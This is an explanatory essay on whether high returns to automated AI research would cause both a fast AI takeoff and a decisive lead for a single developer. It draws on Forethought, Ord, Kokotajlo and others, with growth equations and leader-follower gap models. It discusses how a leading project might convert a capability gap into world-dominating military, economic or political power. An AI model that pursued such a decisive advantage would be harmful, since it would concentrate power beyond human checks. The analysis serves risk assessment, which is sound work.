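# Would a Software-Only Intelligence Explosion Cause Both a Fast AI Takeoff and a Decisive Lead?

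## What is the claim that one cause would produce both a fast takeoff and a decisive lead?

A software-only intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI software, the better software makes those systems better researchers, and progress keeps speeding up even though the stock of computer chips stays fixed. People who worry about it mostly fear that AI might advance in months as much as it recently did in years, leaving governments and safety researchers little time to respond, and that one developer might get so far ahead that nobody could restrain it. Estimates of how likely AI is to concentrate power often list these as two separate risk factors. The common-cause claim is that high returns to automated AI research would produce both, and that treating them as independent is therefore a mistake.

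### How AI could improve AI

Better AI comes from chips, software and researchers. Chips supply computing power, or compute, which a developer uses to train models, run experiments and run finished models. Software is nearly everything else. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) gives as examples training algorithms, improvements after the main training run, synthetic data, and methods that let a model use more compute on a hard question. Researchers produce the software by proposing a change, writing the code, testing it on some chips and keeping what works.

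Software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work that a fixed amount of computing yields. If it doubles, a data centre can run twice as many copies of a model of the same quality with no new chips. When those copies are doing AI research, the gain adds to the research effort. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better systems, which enlarge it again.

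The first increase in the research workforce could be very large. A leading company employs thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues take the roughly 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) that OpenAI alone can generate in a day and divide by the roughly 500,000 tokens a model produced on research tasks of up to eight hours. They get about 20 million researchers' worth of work per day, with a tenfold uncertainty either way. This assumes that an expert-level system would need about as much computing per task as today's systems. If it needed a hundred times as much, the figure would drop to 200,000, still far more people than any AI company has.

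### One mechanism and several outcomes

A fast takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities advance as much in months as they recently did in years, whatever the cause. A software-only intelligence explosion is one mechanism that could produce it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a fast takeoff more strictly, as one that takes minutes to days, and called one that takes months or years "moderate", according to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*.

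A lead is also an outcome, and it can be measured in two ways. The time lag is the number of months between the leader reaching a capability and a follower reaching it. The capability gap is how much better the leader's AI is than the follower's at the same moment. If the follower is six months behind at the recent pace, its AI is worse by half a year of progress. If the leader then spends six months moving ten times as fast, the same six-month lag becomes a gap of five years of progress at the old pace.

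A lead is decisive if it is large and lasting enough for its holder to overpower or permanently outgrow its rivals. Neither measure is enough to determine this. Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" is narrower. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, quotes its definition as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes an economic version, which distinguishes advantages that reinforce themselves from first-mover gains that erode as rivals invest and imitate.

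The mechanism, a fast takeoff and a decisive lead can each occur without the others. Rapid growth in chip production could cause a fast takeoff. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar point out in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a government could create a project with a lead of many years by merging its country's AI projects, which would not require any acceleration. An explosion could also start but run out of improvements before it produced a fast takeoff or a large lead. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, so speed is part of their definition and only the lead needs an argument. If the term covers only the mechanism, both speed and the lead need an argument.

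### The argument in six premises

Spelled out, the common-cause claim is a chain:

1. **Automation.** AI systems come to do all, or nearly all, of the work of AI research. (Supports speed and lead.)
2. **High returns.** Doubling the cumulative research effort more than doubles software efficiency. (Supports speed and lead.)
3. **Enough compute.** A fixed stock of chips does not hold the research back, for instance by limiting experiments. (Supports speed and lead.)
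4. **A first mover.** One developer reaches this point before the others. (Supports the lead.)
5. **No timely copying.** Rivals cannot acquire the leader's advances soon enough to matter. (Supports the lead.)
6. **Conversion.** The leader can turn its capability gap into military, economic or political power. (Supports the lead.)

Every premise needed for a fast takeoff is also needed for a decisive lead, so if a developer gains a decisive lead by this route, a fast takeoff has happened too. But a fast takeoff does not guarantee a decisive lead, because high returns apply to AI research in general, and a follower with enough chips can get them too, some months later. Someone could accept automation, high returns and enough compute, expect a very fast takeoff, and still think that several developers will go through it at roughly the same time.

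Premises 4 and 5 also depend on a question of degree. Somebody always gets there first, so being first matters only if the time lag is long compared with the pace of the explosion. How much diffusion matters also depends on that pace. Diffusion is the spread of capabilities from leaders to followers through publications, product access, departing staff, imitation and theft. A rival that needs four months to make use of a stolen method is doing well at today's pace, but may be doing badly if the leader has made several years' worth of progress in that time. So the claims of a fast takeoff and a decisive lead share three premises, and the speed of the takeoff also affects the lead directly.

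### What a common cause does to an estimate

Two events have a common cause when one thing makes both of them more likely. A drought, for example, raises the chance of both a failed harvest and a forest fire, even though the failed harvest doesn't start the fire. If an insurer estimated how often both happen in the same year by multiplying their separate frequencies, the estimate would be too low. Multiplying is only correct when learning that one event happened doesn't change the probability of the other. If the harvest failed, the year was probably dry, so a fire was more likely too.

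Multiplying the chance of a fast takeoff by the chance that one developer gets far ahead gives the chance of both only if the two are independent. If high research returns make both more likely, a big lead is more likely in futures with a fast takeoff, and the multiplication gives too low a number. A new measurement of research returns should then move both estimates in the same direction.

How closely a shared cause ties a fast takeoff to a decisive lead depends on how often each outcome has other causes. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give three reasons why the number of frontier AI projects might shrink: accelerating progress, the rising cost of training, and government centralisation. If a project got ahead through money or by government decree, we could infer little about takeoff speed from its lead. The connection is weaker if such routes account for more of the total chance of a decisive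 lead.

### Who has argued for it

The idea of machines designing better machines is much older than the claim that this would cause both a fast takeoff and a decisive lead. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a good enough machine could start designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur. In his better-known 1965 version, quoted in Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), ultraintelligent machines would design still better machines, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". That passage is about machines surpassing people and doesn't mention one machine's owner getting ahead of another's.

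In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a faster takeoff makes a decisive strategic advantage more likely, because a machine that became strongly superintelligent months before the next one might have enough time to deal with any competitor. He considered speed a strong reason to expect such an advantage but not a requirement, since the leading project might gain one "even if the takeoff is not fast". Readers have tended to treat speed as the most important part of the argument. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* identifies a very rapid takeoff as Bostrom's major argument for the advantage and challenges it for that reason. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without rapid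 change, he saw little reason to regard AI as exceptional, which is close to saying that a fast takeoff and a decisive lead would occur together.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) tried to separate a decisive lead from a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo imagined a transition like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and gave a chance of 30% or more that a single project could still gain a decisive advantage. The project would hoard its own innovations while using everyone else's public ones. Kokotajlo added that an intelligence explosion would make the gap grow even faster. Kokotajlo later attached a note to the post saying that the original argument "made a big mistake", so the 30% estimate is unreliable.

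Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, stated flatly in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar later argued that the first project to automate AI research might quickly develop capabilities far beyond its competitors', and that once progress accelerates, a delay of months could amount to an enormous gap. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue that power could become concentrated in one country, or even one company, if the explosion is large enough for the frontrunner to pull very far ahead.

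Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, write that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. They add that diffusion could preserve checks on power. The summary on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, refers more broadly to modest leads in AI capability becoming decisive. That is a bigger claim, because a state that already leads in military operations has the means to use better AI, whereas a company with the best model still has to turn capability into power, which is the step in premise 6.

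Ord comes closest to making the common-cause claim. Ord thinks the self-improvement that speeds up AI progress would also widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. But Ord mentions this only in passing, and the paper's mathematical model covers the growth of one AI system, with no second developer.

### Why the claim is about software in particular

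AI could also design better chips, and AI-controlled robots could build more of them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill compare three kinds of intelligence explosion by how many of these feedback loops each requires. Their percentages are rough guesses at the probability that progress would accelerate after full automation, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation or conflict.

| Explosion | What AI has to automate | Slowest step | Who would control it | Concentration of power | Chance of acceleration |
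|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software-only | AI research | Training new models (months) | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the US | Potentially very high | about 50% |
| Chip-technology | AI research and chip research | Fitting new technology into factories and printing the chips (many months) | The same owners, with indirect influence for chip suppliers in places such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | Lower | about 75% |
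| Full-stack | AI research, chip research and chip production | Building new factories (years) | The owners of chips and algorithms, the chip supply chain and much of heavy industry, possibly including China and the Gulf states | Lowest | about 90% |

A developer in a software-only explosion already has what it needs to keep improving its AI. Once it needs better chips, it depends on firms in several countries, which can bargain, refuse, or sell the same chips to its rivals. Needing new factories would also make it depend on mines, power stations and builders.

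The last two columns show that the explosion that would concentrate power most is also the one these authors think least likely to accelerate. The one they are most confident would accelerate would spread power most widely. So fast progress by itself is weak evidence of a coming decisive lead, because the lead also depends on which loop is producing the progress.

The three explosions could also follow one another. In a "rapid" scenario, a large software explosion improves technology enough to shorten the delays in making chips, so the later explosions start quickly. Whoever led in software could then carry that lead into hardware. In a "bumpy" scenario, the software explosion slows after raising effective compute (computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the software) about a thousandfold, and hardware takes over slowly. That would be a fast takeoff followed by a plateau, and the leader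 would have to keep its advantage through the plateau while rivals caught up and chip suppliers gained influence.

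## How do high research returns make progress accelerate?

AI software gets harder to improve as researchers use up the easy ideas. If AI systems do the research, each improvement also enlarges the research workforce. Progress speeds up only if the larger workforce more than offsets the added difficulty, and economists have an equation for comparing the two effects.

### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe innovation in general. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI in this form:

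> dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is software efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it is improving. E is research effort, which we can think of as the number of researchers at work.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster research goes when more people work at once. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only 41% faster, because researchers duplicate each other's work or struggle to divide it up.

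The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

> growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

If β is 1, each doubling of software efficiency halves the growth rate that a given team can achieve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already made and can't repeat, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

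Better software doesn't increase the number of human researchers, so a team of fixed size makes a smaller percentage gain each year, and steady growth requires a team that keeps growing. If research effort grows at a steady rate, software efficiency eventually grows λ/β times as fast. This ratio, called r, measures the returns to research. If r is 2, software efficiency doubles twice each time cumulative research effort doubles.

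### Closing the loop

Under full automation, the number of researchers doubles whenever software efficiency does, so E = kA, where k depends on the number of chips. Putting this into the growth rate gives:

> growth rate of A = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β (that is, if r is above 1), the percentage growth rate rises as the software improves. If the two are equal, the rate stays constant, and if λ is smaller, it falls.

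Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the three cases with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double software efficiency. The same chips can then run two AI researchers, then four after the next doubling, and so on. Which case occurs depends on how many more papers each doubling takes.

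| Papers needed, compared with the previous doubling | r | Months taken by successive doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as many | 0.63 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | Progress slows |
| 2 times as many | 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 times as many | 1.71 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | Progress accelerates |

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows, but progress still accelerates if the difficulty grows more slowly than the workforce.

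*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition, that progress accelerates when a 1% rise in A increases dA/dt by more than 1%, counting all of A's effects on dA/dt. Here A affects dA/dt through the difficulty of finding ideas, which contributes 1−β, and the size of the workforce, which contributes λ. The sum of these exceeds 1 exactly when r does. The strength of each effect can change as AI improves, so acceleration at one moment doesn't guarantee that it will continue.

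The shakiest step is E = kA. It is straightforward if better software only means more copies of the same AI. But much software progress makes AI more capable instead, so Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to those gains, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Tadepalli objects to treating the quantity and quality of researchers as interchangeable at all. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

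Tadepalli therefore splits research into tasks, some of which only humans can do at first, and finds two conditions for acceleration:

> efficiency returns: λη/β > 1
>
> capability returns: λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

Here A is the general level of AI technology. When it rises by 1%, the research work that each chip can do rises by η%, and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. The smaller of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates, so a high r for efficiency isn't enough. But AI never has to automate every task, provided the human share shrinks fast enough.

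### A tenfold acceleration in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with full automation and no shortage of compute or data. They average existing estimates from three areas of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Since λ−β is 0.39, each doubling of software efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

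Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, in line with recent progress in training efficiency. The second takes about 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. The pace of progress rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine, and these take 17 months in all. By then, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

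The equation can't hold for much longer than that. If the doublings kept shrinking at the same rate, infinitely many of them would fit into the following seven weeks. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and attributes the infinity partly to treating feedback as continuous. In reality, each round of improvement takes time, because people or AI systems have to design, train and test the next system. Ord calls this the generation time, and proves that growth can't become infinite by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. If it reaches a minimum instead, and each round improves AI by the same percentage, progress settles into steady exponential growth at a much faster rate than before.

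The λ value of 1.40 is also strange. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work. A thousandfold increase would make progress about 16,000 times as fast. Chan and colleagues avoid this implication by starting from today's pace, with no jump when automation arrives, and they warn that economists have checked such models only against growth of a few percent a year.

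The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it does so also depends on λ. If λ were 0.3, with β reduced to keep r at 1.39, each doubling would take 94% as long as the last, and a tenfold acceleration would take about 40 doublings and six years.

### How many automated researchers?

A developer that automated its research could start at a faster pace than today's, because it could immediately put far more researchers to work. Chan and colleagues put the number at about 20 million. In 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough chips to run about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks that AI could already do, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million. By comparison, all the frontier AI companies together had roughly 10,000 employees.

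Epoch AI used the same method as Chan and colleagues, but started from about 19 trillion tokens a day and measured a day's human work in two ways. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which would mean 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used 800,000 to 8 million tokens on software tasks to do what a person does in a working day, which would mean 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a rough estimate of the human brain's gives only about 100,000 workers.

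These figures count chips that were mostly serving customers, so a developer would have to divert them to research. Eth and Davidson also consider it possible that the first AI able to do all the work would need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people until efficiency improved.

A very large workforce might not speed up research in proportion to its size. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts research with ordinary production, where doubling all the inputs to a factory at least doubles its output because the owner can build a second identical factory. Two research teams that do the same work produce the same paper twice, and the second copy adds almost nothing. How far millions of AI researchers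 could avoid this duplication depends on how well they can divide up problems and combine the results.

### Simulating the explosion

Davidson and Tom Houlden combine the initial jump with the feedback loop in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation begins when one developer fully automates its AI research. It assumes that the stock of chips stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review.

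They define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much thinking, but in their simple economic model it makes software progress only 15 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of only 2.8, because researchers duplicate each other's work and the compute for experiments doesn't grow. Thinking 30 times as fast helps more, multiplying the speed by a further 5.5, because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work.

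In a survey, five AI researchers' answers implied a 10-fold speed-up in software progress when they estimated the total directly, and a 28-fold speed-up when they estimated each source separately. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8-fold, partly because less capable AI would already have found many of the easy improvements.

The three main parameters are the initial speed-up, the returns to research, and the distance to the limits of software. A fourth, which they consider less important, is λ adjusted for the fixed amount of compute.

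| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Adjusted λ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Each run draws a value for every parameter at random from its range. The simulation then moves forward one doubling of software at a time, with each doubling taking 2^(λ(1/r−1)) times as long as the last. It lowers r by the same amount at every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the limits. The results are probabilities of squeezing several years of progress into a short time:

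| Amount of AI progress, at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Three years is about the time between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, or between the first ChatGPT and OpenAI's o3. Davidson and Houlden assume that software contributed only half of recent overall progress and that more compute contributed the rest. Software alone therefore has to advance by six years' worth to match three years of overall progress. In a variant where automation arrives gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, mostly because that variant starts earlier, with higher returns and more room for improvement.

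The parameter ranges involve a lot of guesswork. Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and trust it to at most one significant figure. More broadly, it seems fairly safe to conclude, as they do, that AI progress could easily be three times as fast over a year, and might be ten times as fast, but would need a new paradigm to be thirty times as fast.

### How far could software improve?

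Hardware limits how good software can get. No program will make a pocket calculator think as well as a top human expert. Once the best possible software is running on the available chips, more research can't improve it and r is zero. An r that starts above 1 must therefore fall below 1 before software reaches that limit.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten beyond the first AI that can automate AI research before reaching its limits. Part of that gain would come from matching the efficiency of human learning. A human brain performs perhaps 10^24 calculations over a lifetime of learning, while they suppose that training such an AI would take 10^28. Matching human learning would therefore make training about 10,000 times as efficient. Allowing for uncertainty, they put this gain between 2 and 6 factors of ten.

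Davidson and Houlden then add 4 to 10 factors of ten for improvements on human learning, because people learn from little data relative to the size of their brains, spend much of their time on things unrelated to their work, and can't copy knowledge directly from one another. Their individual guesses added up to as much as 14 factors of ten, but they cut the upper end to 10 because 14 seemed too high and some gains might overlap. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate about 12 factors of ten in total by similar reasoning.

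All of these figures go far beyond past experience. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2 about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, slightly under three factors of ten. Some researchers expect the gains to run out much sooner. Davidson and Houlden note that Erdil and Barnett doubt an explosion would last for more than one factor of ten.

An explosion could also stop well short of what software can ultimately achieve. Ord lists several lower limits, including the best that neural networks can do, a lack of training data in some fields, and flaws in the AI that started the process. No one knows how r would fall as software improved. It might stay high until software was close to its limits, or drop early because further progress required enormous experiments.

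### Fast progress without acceleration

Progress can be fast without accelerating. Ord gives the simplest case, in which automation makes AI research ten times as fast and the pace then stays constant. Each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

Progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. Eth and Davidson consider an r of 0.7, with software doubling in the first month after automation. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the one before, yet software still improves about 30-fold within a year. They describe this as comparable to the recent yearly gain from software and chips combined, so it would not be a fast takeoff by itself. A larger initial jump would make it one. Under Davidson and Houlden's formula, a 32-fold jump would fit three years of overall progress into about eight months if r stayed at 0.7, or longer if r fell.

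With r at 1.2, Davidson and Houlden's median, progress accelerates, but each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last. By the time software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limits, r has fallen below 1. If every parameter takes its median value, the pace never reaches one and a half times its level just after the initial eightfold jump, so nearly all the speed comes from that jump.

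High returns are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a fast takeoff. A big enough jump at the moment of automation could cause a fast takeoff even if r is below 1, and progress could accelerate too slowly to matter if r is only slightly above 1. The size of the jump depends mainly on how many automated researchers the chips can run and how well those researchers can work in parallel.

Returns matter more for how long the fast period lasts and how fast progress gets. In Eth and Davidson's model, if r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so if the first takes a month, the next three take 19, 12 and 8 days. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, ten years of progress in one year generally requires returns to stay high until software has improved more than ten-billion-fold. A new measurement of r should therefore change the estimated chance of ten years of progress in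 one year more than the estimated chance of three years of progress in one year.

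## How would the same feedback loop widen a leader's advantage?

The growth equation describes one developer working alone. A simple way to add a second is to assume it does exactly what the first did, but τ (tau) months later. It has the same number of chips, its research yields equal gains, and it copies nothing from the leader.

The capability gap is then the progress the leader has made in the past τ months. If progress speeds up, the leader gets further in those months and the gap grows, as Ord expects, even though the follower is progressing as fast as the leader did at the same stage.

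### The same curve, three months later

With s standing for λ−β, the growth equation under full automation becomes:

> dA/dt = c · A^(1+s)

The constant c depends on the number of chips. If s is above 0, so that progress accelerates, the solution is:

> A(t) = [s · c · (T − t)]^(−1/s)

T is the blow-up time, at which the model would make software infinitely efficient, so the formula is only worth using well before T.

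The follower's efficiency at time t is the leader's efficiency at time t−τ. Dividing one by the other removes c and leaves:

> leader's efficiency ÷ follower's efficiency = ((T − t + τ) / (T − t))^(1/s)

As t approaches T, the bottom of the fraction shrinks towards zero while the top shrinks only towards τ, so the ratio grows. If s is 0, growth is steady and the ratio stays constant. If s is below 0, growth slows down and the ratio falls towards 1.

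In all three cases, the follower reaches each capability level exactly τ months after the leader. High returns therefore widen the capability gap without changing the time lag, so anyone tracking only the lag would miss this.

The table shows the leader's efficiency as a multiple of the follower's when the follower is three months behind. One column uses the figures from Chan and colleagues, where s is 0.39 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, which puts T at about 19 months. The other columns change the returns but keep the first doubling at 4.5 months.

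| Months since the leader automated its research | s = 0.39 (r = 1.39) | s = 0.195 (r = 1.39, with λ and β both halved) | s = 0 (r = 1) | s = −0.3 (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 17 | 10.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. They are based on the assumptions that both developers are on the same curve at month 0, that they have equal and fixed numbers of chips, that neither compute nor data limits their progress, and that s stays constant.

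At a ratio of about ten, the leader gets ten times as much AI work from each chip, by running more copies or better ones. That is 3.4 doublings, which would have taken 15 months at the pace when the example began. So a three-month lag, which used to equal about three months of progress, now equals 15 months of progress at that original pace.

The result is very sensitive to s. The second column has the same r as the first, but the gap takes about 30 months to reach tenfold. So r determines whether the gap grows, but not how quickly. In the first column, the gap would be 35-fold one month after the last row, because month 18 is so close to the blow-up time.

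### A gap without acceleration

The gap can widen even if progress never accelerates after automation. Suppose automation makes software progress eight times as fast, Davidson and Houlden's median estimate, and the pace then stays constant. If the leader automates three months before the follower, it makes 24 months' worth of progress in that time, measured at the old pace, while the follower makes three.

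By the time the follower automates too, the leader's advantage has grown from three months of progress to 24 months of progress at the old pace. If software efficiency doubled every 4.5 months at that pace, the leader's software is 40 times as efficient as the follower's. The gap then stops growing because both are moving at the same speed.

In Davidson and Houlden's median case, the initial jump that produced nearly all the speed would also produce most of the capability gap. A fast takeoff and a large gap could therefore have the same cause even if r were below 1, although the gap would then start to shrink once both developers had automated.

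The formula also treats progress as smooth, whereas real systems arrive in generations. If the leader takes six months to design, train and test each new system, a follower three months behind matches the leader half the time and is one generation behind the rest of the time. If a generation takes three weeks, the same follower is always at least four generations behind. If the generation time reached a minimum and growth became steady, the gap would settle at a constant size that depends on how many generations fit into the lag.

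Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same type of equation to national economies. If one economy is eight times as large as another and both grow at the same constant rate, it remains eight times as large. But if both economies' growth rates rise with size in the same way, the larger one grows faster and the ratio between them increases.

People who expect a faster explosion estimate much larger gaps. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson estimated that a six-month lag in *AI 2027* would mean about a millionfold gap in effective compute. *AI 2027* is a scenario of very rapid progress that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025. The gap might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much smarter. A millionfold gain in six months is a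 doubling every nine days. With s at 0.39, a six-month lag would produce only a 35-fold gap by month 17.

### When the leader also has more chips

Now suppose the leader has twice as much compute as the follower for running automated researchers. In Ord's version of the equation, compute enters as C^λ, so doubling it makes progress 2^λ times as fast at every level of software. The follower needs 2^λ times as long to get between any two levels, so the time lag grows too.

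In the next table, both developers start on the same day with the same software, and the leader's only advantage is extra compute. Adjusting β keeps s at 0.39.

| Improvement in software efficiency | Leader reaches it in month | Follower reaches it if λ = 1 | Follower reaches it if λ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.5 | 9 | 12 |
| 8-fold | 11 | 21 | 28 |
| 512-fold | 17 | 35 | 46 |

If λ is 1, the follower takes twice as long to make the same progress, and by the last row it is 17 months behind. If λ is 1.4, it takes 2.6 times as long and is 28 months behind. The capability gap at month 17 is about 70-fold in the first case and 110-fold in the second, far more than the tenfold gap from a three-month head start. The leader also runs its better software on twice as many chips, so its automated workforce is about 140 or 220 times as large as the follower's.

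More chips would help a follower just as much. If a follower τ months behind has twice the leader's compute and has also automated its research, it catches up after τ/(2^λ−1) months. For a follower three months behind, that is three months if λ is 1 and 13 months if λ is 0.3.

Kokotajlo encountered this effect in the LessWrong discussion while trying to show that even a small country could outgrow the world. In the example, Israel had a six-month lead and 5% of the world's compute, while the United States had more than ten times as much compute. Kokotajlo then conceded that the example didn't work because the United States would probably catch up quickly.

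Several followers could also outpace a leader that had more chips than any one of them if they pooled their chips and shared their results. Similarly, Forethought notes that a country with 25% of world output couldn't outgrow the rest by refusing to trade if the other countries traded with one another, since together they would be the larger economy. The followers would have to cooperate closely, though, because if they worked separately, each would still be a small follower.

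These results depend heavily on λ, and a value above 1 is doubtful. Ord follows the usual economic assumption that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Trammell goes further and argues that only a limited number of researchers can usefully work at once with the tools available. Beyond that limit, a developer would gain nothing from using extra chips to run more researchers until the tools improved.

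The figure of 1.4 is an average of estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, 2025), which uses the number of published papers to measure research effort. Counting papers in one field misses ideas that come from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which owe much to computer vision.

Ho and Whitfill also had only average rates of software progress, so they assumed that progress had been constant. If research effort and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, the data determine the ratio of λ to β but not either value. A λ of 0.7 and a β of 0.5 would fit as well as 1.4 and 1.0. With the smaller values, a follower with half the leader's compute would need only 1.6 times as long to reach each level.

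The calculation also assumes that chips are useful only for running researchers. If experiments need chips too, a leader would have to double its compute for both purposes to get the full 2^λ.

### Can a short lead be enough in a faster world?

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a lead becomes more valuable as progress speeds up, even if many projects take part in the takeoff. Kokotajlo pointed out that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived, and thought that at several points in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. If progress became 10 times as fast, a three-year lead would give the same advantage as those 30 years, and at 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months would be enough.

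The historical comparison is loose, because an army sent back 30 years would soon need fuel and spare parts that the older economy couldn't supply. But the general idea is plausible, and Kokotajlo thought it was normal for a technology company to have a lead of a few months or years.

No country kept such a lead during the Industrial Revolution, but Kokotajlo argued that a single AI project could, because it would have far fewer secrets to guard than a whole economy. England tried to keep its inventions at home by law, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints. Kokotajlo also didn't expect leaks to speed up nearly as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, and still took four more years to build its own.

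In the post's main scenario, the leader starts a year ahead, but leaks and sales reduce its lead to six months. The post equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. But if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months is equivalent to 5 to 50 years. The argument needs 30 years, so progress would have to be at least 60 times as fast.

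A few months later Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake in the original argument. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that the mistake was to confuse a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains ten ideas a year, so it is three years behind. If the rival then progresses ten times as fast, it gains 100 ideas a year and can make up the 30 in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would now need 300 secret ideas.

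Kokotajlo explains the difference with two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car passes each point three seconds after the first. The same happens if both projects depend entirely on their own secret research, which is the case the two-developer formula describes.

Suppose the leading project makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public research, which speeds up the second project just as much. The gap in capability between them grows only slightly. Since both projects are now advancing much faster, the second needs far less time to reach the leader's current level.

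So the time lag shrinks, and the capability gap hardly grows. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to 30 years during the 20th century. The review still argues that a shorter lead is enough in a faster world. It also suggests that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

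How much of this applies to a software-only explosion depends on where the leader's acceleration comes from. If its own AI systems make nearly all the new discoveries and it keeps them secret, very little of the acceleration reaches its rivals. The share of discoveries the leader makes itself could grow during the explosion. A developer that makes 10% of the discoveries it uses would make just over half of them if its own research became ten times as fast and public research continued as before. If its research became 100 times as fast, the share would be 92%.

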